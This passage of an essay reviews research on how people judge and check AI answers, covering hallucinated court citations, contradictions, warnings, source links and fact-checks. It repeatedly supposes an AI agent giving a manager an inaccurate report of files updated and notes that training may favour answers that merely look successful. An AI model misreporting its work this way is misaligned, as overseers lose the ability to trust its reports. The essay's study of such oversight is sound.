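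These studies mostly concern how people rate a text or whoever is responsible for it. A reader can think less of an article because a machine wrote it and still believe the election result it reports. Readers can also consider the use of AI illegitimate without thinking that the AI got its facts wrong. And a label is informative only to people who would otherwise have assumed a human author, whereas people who type a question into ChatGPT already know that an AI wrote the answer.

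An advantage of Dibia's own study is that nobody asked the readers about AI. He searched 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books for suspicions that an AI had written the book, much as researchers search thought lists for mentions of lying. He found them in 4.4% of the reviews. They were common only for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews raised them, and no other category exceeded 6%. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that fluent AI text may be weakening people's default belief in what they read. Dibia's figures offer little support for that, since even dissatisfied readers rarely mentioned suspecting AI authorship, although a single collection of reviews can't show a trend.

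An experiment in which people rejected what an AI told them poses a more serious challenge. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to read ten short accounts, half of them lies, of events such as car accidents and operations. Each account appeared beside an AI lie detector's verdict, on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The lie detector wasn't real, and the researchers had generated its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

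Participants moved the AI's verdict an average of 19 points out of 100 towards "truth" when it called an account a lie, but only 5 points towards "lie" when it called an account true. They moved verdicts less when the AI was more accurate, but with the better detector the shifts were still 17 and 3 points.

Participants also departed further from the AI's most confident accusations. Some of that is built into the scale, because a person who ignored the AI and always marked the middle would be further from its confident verdicts than from its hesitant ones. But the scale is the same length in both directions, so it can't explain why people resisted accusations so much more than reassurances.

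Loconte and colleagues explain the difference partly through truth-default theory, in which an accusation without reasons isn't enough to overturn people's initial belief in the account. People may also be reluctant to call someone a liar wrongly. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of distrust in AI, because participants saw two conflicting claims, could not believe both, and often sided with the person. A manager reading an AI agent's report that 15 files are up to date has no opposing human account to believe instead. Overconfidence also played some part, since participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts.

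Older research on algorithms produced similarly conflicting findings. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it afterwards, even when avoiding it was an error. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Few researchers now treat either as a general attitude to machines. Jones and colleagues describe people as trusting computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

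Their own results suggest one of those circumstances. In the experiment with human advisers, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. GPT-5 persuaded them 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, but only 55% of the time if it had been wrong in two of them. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore held mistakes against the AI more than against a person, much as Dietvorst and his colleagues would have predicted. But they could do so only because the researchers pointed the mistakes out. In the second experiment, where nobody did, four mistakes in a row did not make the chatbot less persuasive, so algorithm aversion offers little protection against errors that nobody has checked for, such as an invented reference.

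### Is it reasonable to defer?

People who accept an AI's answer without checking it may be choosing reasonably. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the check would catch, and how much harm an error would do. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in 20 and a five-minute check would catch every error. A person who always checks spends an average of 100 minutes for each error found, so checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would be worse than losing 100 minutes.

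Their data support the argument better than the word "surrender" implies. The chatbot in the first study was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would tolerate in practice. Yet participants with access to it averaged about 51% correct across all the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. If people kept using it the same way, access would raise their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

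Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because their AI was almost always wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to expect. The participants didn't know which AI they were using and never learned whether its answers were correct, and many may have used better systems before. When the researchers tried the same questions on leading models, those models were often right about most of them. The only question they all failed was the hardest, which asks what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Under the payment rule, it made sense to answer whenever the chance of being right seemed better than even, and paid participants with access to the AI put their confidence at 73.5 on average. They overestimated the AI's accuracy, but given what they believed, most of them were probably right to answer.

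The case for deferring is also weak here because people can weigh the odds sensibly only if they have some idea of how often the AI is wrong at the task, and Jones and colleagues found that people do not learn this merely by using it. People also defer inconsistently when they have been shown the odds. Participants with the 89% lie detector were worse at telling lies from truths than the detector alone, scoring 0.76 compared with its 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

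The effort of checking can't justify every failure to check either. It takes a few seconds to add 10 cents to $1.10 and see that the total is too high. People who accept a wrong answer to a puzzle like that may have decided that a chatbot is better at arithmetic than they are, but they are also among the people most likely never to have wondered whether the answer was right.

Even people with good reason to trust an AI can go wrong when it makes many claims at once. If each of the 15 claims in an agent's report has a 95% chance of being true, it is reasonable to believe any one of them. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 are true is only 46%, so a manager who accepts the whole report because of the agent's record is more likely than not to accept at least one false claim.

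## Does a contradiction make people doubt an AI's answer?

A manager who would otherwise accept an agent's whole report might doubt it after noticing a contradiction. The report's first sentence could give the number of updated files as 15 while a table below lists 14. The agent could also give a different total when the manager asks again, or claim to have updated a file that the manager deleted last week. Any careful reader can notice that 15 and 14 don't match, but someone has to ask twice to notice the changed total, and has to know about the deletion to notice the false claim about the file. In Levine's terms, the first two contradictions are failures of coherence, and the third is a failure of correspondence.

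### Contradictions within one answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard two-choice questions each, along with answers from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to three sources, and each participant saw every combination once. The researchers had warned participants that Theta's answers could be inaccurate or inconsistent even when they sounded convincing.

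| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask it anything else. Links helped more, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, while those who had links but didn't open any gave the right answer 24.2% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more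 links.

Kim and colleagues also reread the explanations and found that three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at over 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. A reader can spot the contradiction without knowing any geography, but only by comparing the two figures. The wording doesn't prompt that comparison, because it describes the 213 million as "a significant majority" and concludes that the claim is accurate.

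According to another explanation, skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. It added that the lung figure was "relative to their tissue composition", which means little but might satisfy a reader who had noticed the contradiction. According to the last explanation, all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but echidnas lay eggs.

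Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. They agreed with unexplained wrong answers 73.2% of the time, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

Many participants probably didn't notice the contradictions. They rated how well Theta justified its answers, and the contradictory explanations averaged 5.13 out of 7, only about half a point less than the consistent ones. But nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, including one who wanted to tell it, "213 isn't two thirds of 430."

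Even the difference of 13.6 percentage points may not be due to the contradictions. They happened to appear in three of the answers, so participants who saw one were also answering different questions from those who didn't. Perhaps more people already doubted that Brazil holds two thirds of the continent's population than doubted some of Theta's other false claims. Researchers could test the contradiction's effect by giving half the participants the original Brazil explanation and the other half a version with the contradiction edited out.

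Noticing a contradiction does seem to help people catch errors. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One was trying to find out whether Tesla unveiled its first car before or after Dropbox was founded in 2007. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, which led to opposite answers. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and got the answer right. But thinking aloud may make people unusually careful. These participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment.

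### Conflicting answers to the same question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to seeing several such answers together. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

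Among participants whose own first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when they saw a single passage or several that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. The dissenting passage reduced switching about equally whether the majority was right (27 of 38 switched) or wrong (11 of 16). Participants became more cautious but not noticeably better at telling when caution was needed, although a modest difference might not show up in groups this small.

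Participants who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI as less capable. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Another felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". However, Lee and colleagues had presented the task as a reading test on the content of the passages, so some people may have repeated the AI's answer without believing it.

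Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants for their own judgments instead. In the first of two studies, 260 people each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the results with three advisers when the majority disagreed with the participant.

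| Prediction | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: advisers split | Switched to a right majority: advisers unanimous | Switched to a right majority: advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting adviser helped people keep correct answers but also made them less likely to follow good advice. When one of five advisers dissented, the share of predictions that participants switched fell from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. The smaller drop for income could be due to chance. When the advisers split three to two, participants' final predictions were no more accurate than their first ones.

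Participants had good reason to follow a unanimous panel. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three wrong only 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is about 93% likely to be right. If they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba's models had learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes can't have been fully independent, but unanimous panels were still highly accurate.

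Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people rely on agreement between an AI's verdicts even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model had judged each car three times: from photographs, from technical specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both, but only half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed with each other.

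Participants treated agreement as confirmation anyway. Seeing that the two verdicts matched made them more likely to accept a right overall verdict (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for people who couldn't see the two verdicts) and less likely to reject a wrong one (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). Seeing that the verdicts conflicted made almost no difference. Participants rejected wrong overall verdicts 46.7% of the time when they could see the conflict and 46.2% when they couldn't. The figures for wrong verdicts come from only eight cars where the two verdicts agreed and eight where they conflicted, so other cars might have given somewhat different results.

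The matching verdicts deserved little weight because both came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice. People don't readily discount this kind of agreement. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which participants counted agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after researchers told them that only independent support should count.

It is less clear why the visible conflict had no effect, when a dissenting voice had made people more cautious in the two earlier experiments. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known what the conflict meant. Or the overall verdict may have seemed to resolve it. Lee and colleagues' readers had to choose for themselves between the passages, whereas someone judging a used car could assume that the model had already weighed the photographs against the specifications. If so, a confident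 summary at the end of an agent's report could stop readers from acting on conflicts in the details above it.

### Contradictions with what the reader knows

People who already know the right answer can catch an AI's error, but only if they trust their own knowledge over its answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 19 participants first named the right country and then read only passages that named the wrong one. All but one switched, though the reading-test format may account for some of this. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had only one adviser and it contradicted their first prediction, they switched 54% of the time for income, 43% for dating and 33% for reoffending. Their first predictions were right only about 64% of the time, so switching often made sense.

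A contradiction between an AI's answer and a reader's memory doesn't show which is wrong. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had heard were accurate or had seen perform well. Readers may therefore doubt their own memory, rather than the answer, when an AI has a good reputation.

People can also reject a right answer because it contradicts what they believe. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the answer is the trench). As a result, Theta's right answers often sounded less plausible than its wrong ones. When it gave no explanation or links, participants rejected nearly a third of its right answers but only about a fifth of its wrong ones. Explanations persuaded some people to accept surprising facts.

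Levine advises listeners to reassess how plausible a claim is as they learn more. He also advises interviewers to investigate before asking questions, so they can compare the answers with what they found. A manager could do the same by checking which files had changed before reading the agent's account of them.

Levine recommends checking any verifiable details, and cites a 2018 paper he wrote with J. P. Blair and T. O. Reimer, *The role of consistency in detecting deception*. Deception researchers had often treated coherence and correspondence (fit with the evidence) as one thing. The three researchers separated them and concluded that correspondence is the better guide. In their four studies, judges paid close attention to correspondence, and fewer of them believed a guilty suspect as the number of conflicts with the evidence rose. This suggests that many people will not be swayed by a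 single conflict.

### How much is consistency worth?

People nevertheless tend to believe that consistency indicates truthfulness and inconsistency indicates deception, which *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* describes as a "consistency heuristic". Liars can exploit this by sticking to one story, and Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that they do so deliberately. Inconsistency between interviews therefore doesn't indicate lying unless the interviewer's questions make the story hard to repeat. Honest people may also contradict themselves because they remember a detail differently the second time.

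An AI model can be consistently wrong without trying to be. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p each time, two attempts will contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p). If the model is right half the time, that is 50%, so asking twice may well expose the problem. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance of a contradiction falls to 9.5%. But it is also 9.5% if the model is right only 5% of the time, which could happen if most of the text it learned from repeats the same misconception. Such a systematic error will recur as reliably as a fact the model has learned well.

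Agreement between repeated answers is still useful because it filters out unsteady guesses. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on 80 out of 100 such questions, 50% of the time on ten, and 5% of the time on the other ten. A single answer would then be right 81.5% of the time. If the model gave the same answer twice, that answer would be right 86% of the time. Ten matching answers in a row would raise the figure only to 89%, because almost all the remaining errors would be systematic.

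A contradiction is stronger evidence than the lack of one, since two claims that contradict each other can't both be true. None of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 for wrong answers did. A reader who rejected those three would have lost no right answers, and the share of explanations supporting right answers would have risen from 50% (12 of 24) to 57% (12 of 21). The proportions could differ in everyday use, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify each wrong answer instead of waiting for it to make mistakes.

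One of the nine consistent but wrong explanations was that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. Its figures, 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas and 1,000 to 2,000 for humans, fit the claim, so a reader looking for a contradiction would find none. The Brazil explanation contradicted itself only because its population figures were roughly right. If ChatGPT had also made up a population of 300 million for Brazil, that would have been 70% of the continent's total, and the explanation would have been consistent. A reader could find the error in either version by checking an atlas.

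## Do warnings, sources and other people's reports prompt checking?

Few readers would check a sentence about Brazil in an atlas unless something prompted them. In everyday life, the prompt is often a contradicting fact that people learn from a source other than the liar. Park, Levine and three colleagues found this in their 2002 study, *How people really detect lies*, which asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they had found out. *In their own words*, a later study of fraud victims, gives the main figures from that study. Third parties had revealed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unprompted confessions 8%, and some students reported a combination. The students had caught only 14.9% of the lies as they were told.

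People may remember dramatic discoveries of lies better than dull ones, so Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, had 25 Spanish students fill in an online form whenever they caught a lie over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies, and in 61% of cases they had suspected nothing until the revealing fact turned up. In the researchers' example, a man's girlfriend says she has to study all weekend, and he later sees a photograph of her at a Saturday night party. Of the 58 clues that exposed the unsuspected lies, 83% were unrelated to the liar's behaviour. Students who did suspect a lie often watched the liar's behaviour, but 14 of the 19 methods they rated most useful relied on other information.

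These students caught 43% of the lies within ten minutes, far more than Park's students had. A diary may capture small lies that people would forget before a researcher asked. Findings about the clues also conflict. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how they had caught lies, and the students mentioned behaviour more often than evidence or other people's reports. But in four earlier studies combined, 82% of the clues came from outside the liar's behaviour.

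All these studies leave out the lies that nobody discovered, so their finding that outside facts expose most lies applies only to the lies people catch. Any study of AI errors has the same problem, including studies of the best-documented errors, which are in court filings.

### Who notices an invented court case?

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing court decisions that chatbots invented. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases worldwide involving invented material by May 2026. By October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker listed 2,203 cases, including 1,264 from 2026.

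Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error, so finding that out requires reading the individual cases. With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a response to the airline's request to dismiss the case, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. The judge, Castel (2023), recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca read the document for style but looked up none of the decisions it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

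Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven of them. Castel searched too and could not find several. He ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions, and LoDuca submitted copies or excerpts of eight. At least six of the decisions Schwartz had cited did not exist, according to Charlotin, and ChatGPT had written their copies too. One of the fakes began as a claim over a man's wrongful death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed it was not a real ruling. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

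Avianca's lawyers had a professional reason to look for faults in the document, and catching this took no special insight because a legal citation gives the volume and page where the decision should appear. LoDuca could have looked there himself before signing.

Schwartz did check at least once. He testified that he had looked for one of the decisions, failed to find it, and assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get hold of. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. By his account, his failed search, the airline's list and the judge's order didn't make him doubt that the decisions existed, because he did not know that ChatGPT could invent one. If so, he could explain all the contrary evidence as a problem with the search. But Schwartz was trying to avoid a penalty when he testified, and Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and consciously avoided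 the truth. We therefore can't tell from this case whether it never occurred to him that the decisions might be invented or he preferred not to pursue the possibility.

In another case, the person who found the fakes had not suspected anything. Michael Wilner, a retired judge, was handling an evidence dispute in an insurance lawsuit, *Lacey v. State Farm*. In his order for C.D. Cal. (2025), the federal trial court for central California, he writes that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the decisions one side cited, and looked them up to learn more. He could not confirm two of them. One was a real decision, but it did not contain the long quotation that the lawyers attributed to it. He discovered the problem much as the students in the Spanish diary study discovered most lies, by coming across a fact that did not fit. A less curious judge might have relied on the brief, and Wilner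 admits that he almost put the false material into an order.

Opposing lawyers often point out invented decisions and judges sometimes find them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Opposing lawyers also miss them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious decisions while preparing for the hearing. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised them. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled for a party who seems to have relied on fake decisions, and that an appeals panel later vacated the order.

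Some fakes, like some lies, are discovered through a confession. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a court filing about an expert witness whose report cited articles that don't exist. According to the defendants, he testified that he had reviewed the articles, and admitted they were false only after the defendants' lawyers had questioned him repeatedly. An AI model can't recall, as a witness can, whether it read an article, so its admission would be weaker evidence.

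Wholly invented decisions are probably over-represented among the known cases because a simple search shows that they don't exist. If a lawyer cites a real decision for a point it doesn't support, a search will find it, and only someone who reads the decision will notice the error. The New York judges found ten misrepresentations of that kind alongside the apparently fictitious decisions.

Judges are also less likely than before to spot a fake citation from memory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. The earliest models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the latest tested. The early models mostly cited landmark decisions, which a lawyer might know well enough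 to notice a mistake. Later models cited more decisions per document, including more obscure ones, so readers had more to look up even though the error rate was lower.

### How often do people open the sources?

Following a link to a source is easier than searching a legal database, but a link only helps someone who already wants to check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes how 900 US adults behaved when Google showed an AI-written summary above its search results. They had agreed to let an app track their browsing, so the figures come from their ordinary searches in March 2025.

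Users clicked on a source in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, even though 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened sources about a quarter of the time, but only after a warning that the answers could be wrong.

People were also less likely to click on the ordinary search results when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%). These differences could partly reflect what people were searching for, rather than the effect of the summaries. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of those with one or two words, and many of the shortest searches are probably attempts to reach a particular website, which requires a click.

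Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone might open a source out of interest, as Wilner did, or check the summary without clicking its links by comparing it with a result further down the page. Others may not have cared whether the answer was exactly right. The data also contain some error, because Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some summaries may have changed by then. Even so, the 1% figure makes it unlikely that people routinely compare AI summaries with the sources they cite.

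Truth-default theory would predict this, because a link doesn't contradict anything or suggest that the answer is wrong. A link may even make the answer seem more trustworthy if readers take sources as a sign that someone has checked them.

### Do standing notices make people more careful?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice appears beside every answer, it doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones. To use the odds in Street's account, a reviewer who puts the odds that a report is true at 9 to 1 should keep them there after reading the notice, since it was just as likely to accompany a false report. The notice could help someone who has never considered that a chatbot might invent things, though a person needs to learn this only once. If Schwartz was telling the truth, this was what he needed to know in March 2023.

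Folkvord, Snelting and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Source Type and Protective Message on the Critical Evaluation*, tested a general warning about fake news on 307 Facebook users. Each user watched a short video of someone scrolling past three news items, about vaccination, climate change and health insurance. Half saw a version with a ten-second warning that "fake news can occur on Facebook". The researchers also varied whether the items came from a reliable outlet, an unreliable one or no named outlet. Information about the outlet affected how critically people said they evaluated the news, but the warning made no significant difference.

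The experiment was a poor test of whether warnings lead to checking, since participants could not click on links in the video. It measured critical evaluation by asking them how often they did things such as verifying a source, from "never" to "always". Their answers may describe long-standing habits, which a ten-second warning is unlikely to change. Participants already distrusted news on Facebook, rating their confidence in it at 2.28 out of 5, so they may have learned nothing new from the warning.

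Folkvord and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning did make false news on Facebook seem less accurate. The two results are compatible because a warning can make people a little less inclined to believe what they read without making them look anything up. Doubting in this way is quicker than checking, but it leaves them not knowing which items are false.

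Experiments with AI systems also suggest that general warnings are not enough. Jones and colleagues warned participants that their chatbot adviser might be wrong, but most still followed it when nobody pointed out its repeated mistakes. The study had no unwarned group, so it cannot show whether the warning had a small effect or none.

A notice that people see every day probably prompts less checking than one they see for the first time. People tend to pay less attention to a repeated stimulus when nothing follows from it, which psychologists call habituation. Folkvord and colleagues showed their warning only once, so their experiment couldn't measure how quickly people stop noticing a disclaimer. A researcher could measure this by showing the notice to half of a group of new chatbot users and tracking how often everyone in the group opens sources over the first few weeks.

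Lawyers have had more alarming warnings, as newspapers have repeatedly reported sanctions since the Avianca case. Despite this publicity, Liu and colleagues found that the number of filings with invented citations kept growing. The growth doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because more people were using AI to write legal documents and courts may have become better at spotting invented citations. Lawyers who read about a sanction may also see it as something that happens to careless people, and not as a warning about their own briefs.

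### Fact-checks as triggers

Markowitz and colleagues suggest that when fact-checkers identify a particular statement as false, they can trigger doubt in people who would otherwise have believed it. Fact-checkers can't check everything a politician says, so they also need something to prompt them to check. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, leaves a misleading impression, is significant and is likely to be repeated. *The Washington Post* tried to cover all of Donald Trump's claims during his first presidency and catalogued 30,573 as false or misleading, while PolitiFact checked 938.

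Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's ratings of Trump's statements with the *Post*'s database. Of the statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the database. The two organisations agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false. This should reassure readers who worry that a fact-check is only one journalist's opinion. However, the database contained no statements that the *Post* had judged true, so the comparison is better evidence of agreement about falsehoods than about truths.

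Readers could conclude very little from the lack of a PolitiFact article about one of Trump's claims, because PolitiFact had checked so few of them. This gap between claims made and claims checked matters more for AI, because a chatbot's answer to one person is even less likely to be fact-checked, since nobody else may ever see it. Rudge was able to expose the invented book in Deloitte's report because the Australian government had published the report. No outside academic would have read the same text if Deloitte had sent it to a private client.

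People may accept an automated fact-check in place of a human one. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults social media posts labeled as false. The labels attributed the verdict to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some cited information that contradicted the post, others pointed to suspicious wording, and the rest gave no reason.

Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. They assumed that a machine would be more objective but would lack human judgment, and these assumptions cancelled out. They preferred labels with some explanation, and found labels that cited evidence easier to understand than labels about wording. But Liao and colleagues also found that labels citing evidence were more likely to make people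 think of a machine's lack of judgment. Readers may therefore resist an AI fact-checker most when it cites evidence, even though that is the kind of reason they can best verify.

A label that cites contrary evidence is still useful because readers can look up the evidence themselves. It points to a failure of correspondence, whereas a label about suspicious wording draws attention to what Levine calls cues. But the experiment measured trust in the fact-checker, so it doesn't show whether readers would have looked up the evidence or noticed if the fact-checker had made a mistake.

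### When does a warning lead to a check?

The court cases suggest that a warning is more likely to prompt a useful check if it identifies the claim, comes before anyone acts on the claim, and is given by someone with independent access to the facts. The cases show how each feature can matter, but also that all three together may not be enough. An experiment would have to vary the features separately to show how much each contributes.

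The list from Avianca's lawyers met all three conditions. It named seven decisions, reached the court before Castel had ruled, and rested on the lawyers' own search. Castel responded by searching for the decisions himself, while Schwartz read the same list and kept defending them. Castel had nothing to lose if the decisions were fake, but Schwartz had already relied on them and, by his own account, did not believe they could be fake.

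A warning that names specific claims can also lead people to check only those claims. When Wilner could not confirm two of the authorities, he emailed the lawyers about them. Later the same day, they sent back a brief without those two citations. About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way, and the new version still contained around half a dozen of the errors. The lawyers had treated his two examples as a complete list. But all the research had come from the same outline, which a colleague at another firm had produced with AI tools, so the two errors were a good reason to doubt the rest. Wilner learned about the AI only after he formally ordered the lawyers to explain what had happened. A reviewer who finds a false claim in an agent's report should ask how the agent came to make it, then check other claims that could have gone wrong in the same way.

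A warning can prevent more if it comes early. The editor queried Topaz's invented reference before the journal published it, so it was easy to correct. In the Georgia case, the losing side had to go to an appeals court. A correction may never reach someone who reads an AI summary, closes the browser and acts on it.

LoDuca's response when Castel ordered him to produce the decisions shows most clearly why checking requires independent access. He asked Schwartz to find them, and Schwartz brought back documents that included fakes ChatGPT had written. LoDuca saw that the documents were incomplete but assumed they were the best Schwartz could find, and told the court that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. He had acted on a specific warning, but the copies of the invented decisions came from the same system that had invented them. Castel got a reliable answer by asking the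 clerk of the court that would have issued the ruling. Similarly, a manager who doubts an agent's claim to have updated 15 files can check a log of changes that the agent did not write.

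## Do people suspect an AI of having a motive?

A used-car buyer may ask for the service record even if nothing seems wrong, because the seller wants the sale. A manager could check an AI agent's change log for a similar reason, without waiting for a contradiction or a warning. But the manager would first have to think of something that might bias the agent towards a favourable report.

### Doubting people who have a reason to lie

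Levine, Rachel Kim and J. P. Blair set out the projected motive model in 2010. It holds that people doubt a speaker who seems to have a reason to lie. The motive is "projected" because the listener attributes it to the speaker, who may not have it. Listeners may also miss a real motive.

The model explains why the participants trusted confessions more than denials. A judge who believes every confession will judge only the true ones correctly. Innocent and guilty suspects both want their denials believed, so a listener who goes by motive will doubt both. Motive separates liars from honest speakers only if liars alone have one, as in the study by Bond and colleagues, where the incentive perfectly indicated who was lying.

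People also struggle to recognize false confessions, even when told to consider that a confession might be false. In *‘I’d know a false confession if I saw one’*, Honts, Kassin and Craig (2013) had 401 students make 3,208 judgments of whether confessions by incarcerated juveniles were true or false. The students' accuracy was poor in both experiments.

In marketing research, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, a shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic may stop hurrying and start comparing prices. People can also use this knowledge when a persuader says nothing false. A salesperson can mislead a customer by leaving out the drawbacks, so a customer who recognises the sales pitch may believe every fact in it and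 still discount the conclusion.

Some people need less prompting than others to suspect a motive. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of reactions to advertising, compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups rated brands alike when the intent to manipulate was obvious and when nothing drew attention to it. The loss-focused group was harsher only when something hinted at the intent without making it obvious. Once the researchers had made the gain-focused group suspicious, it reacted much as the loss-focused group did.

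### Whose motive would it be?

A car seller makes the claims and also profits from the sale. With an AI, a user might suspect a motive in either the system or its developer. The system itself earns nothing from a sale, although its training may have favoured answers that look successful. The developer has a business to run and may sell advertising. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports a test of 50,000 prompts in which ads appeared for between 25% and 30% of commercial queries. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined who sees these ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers.

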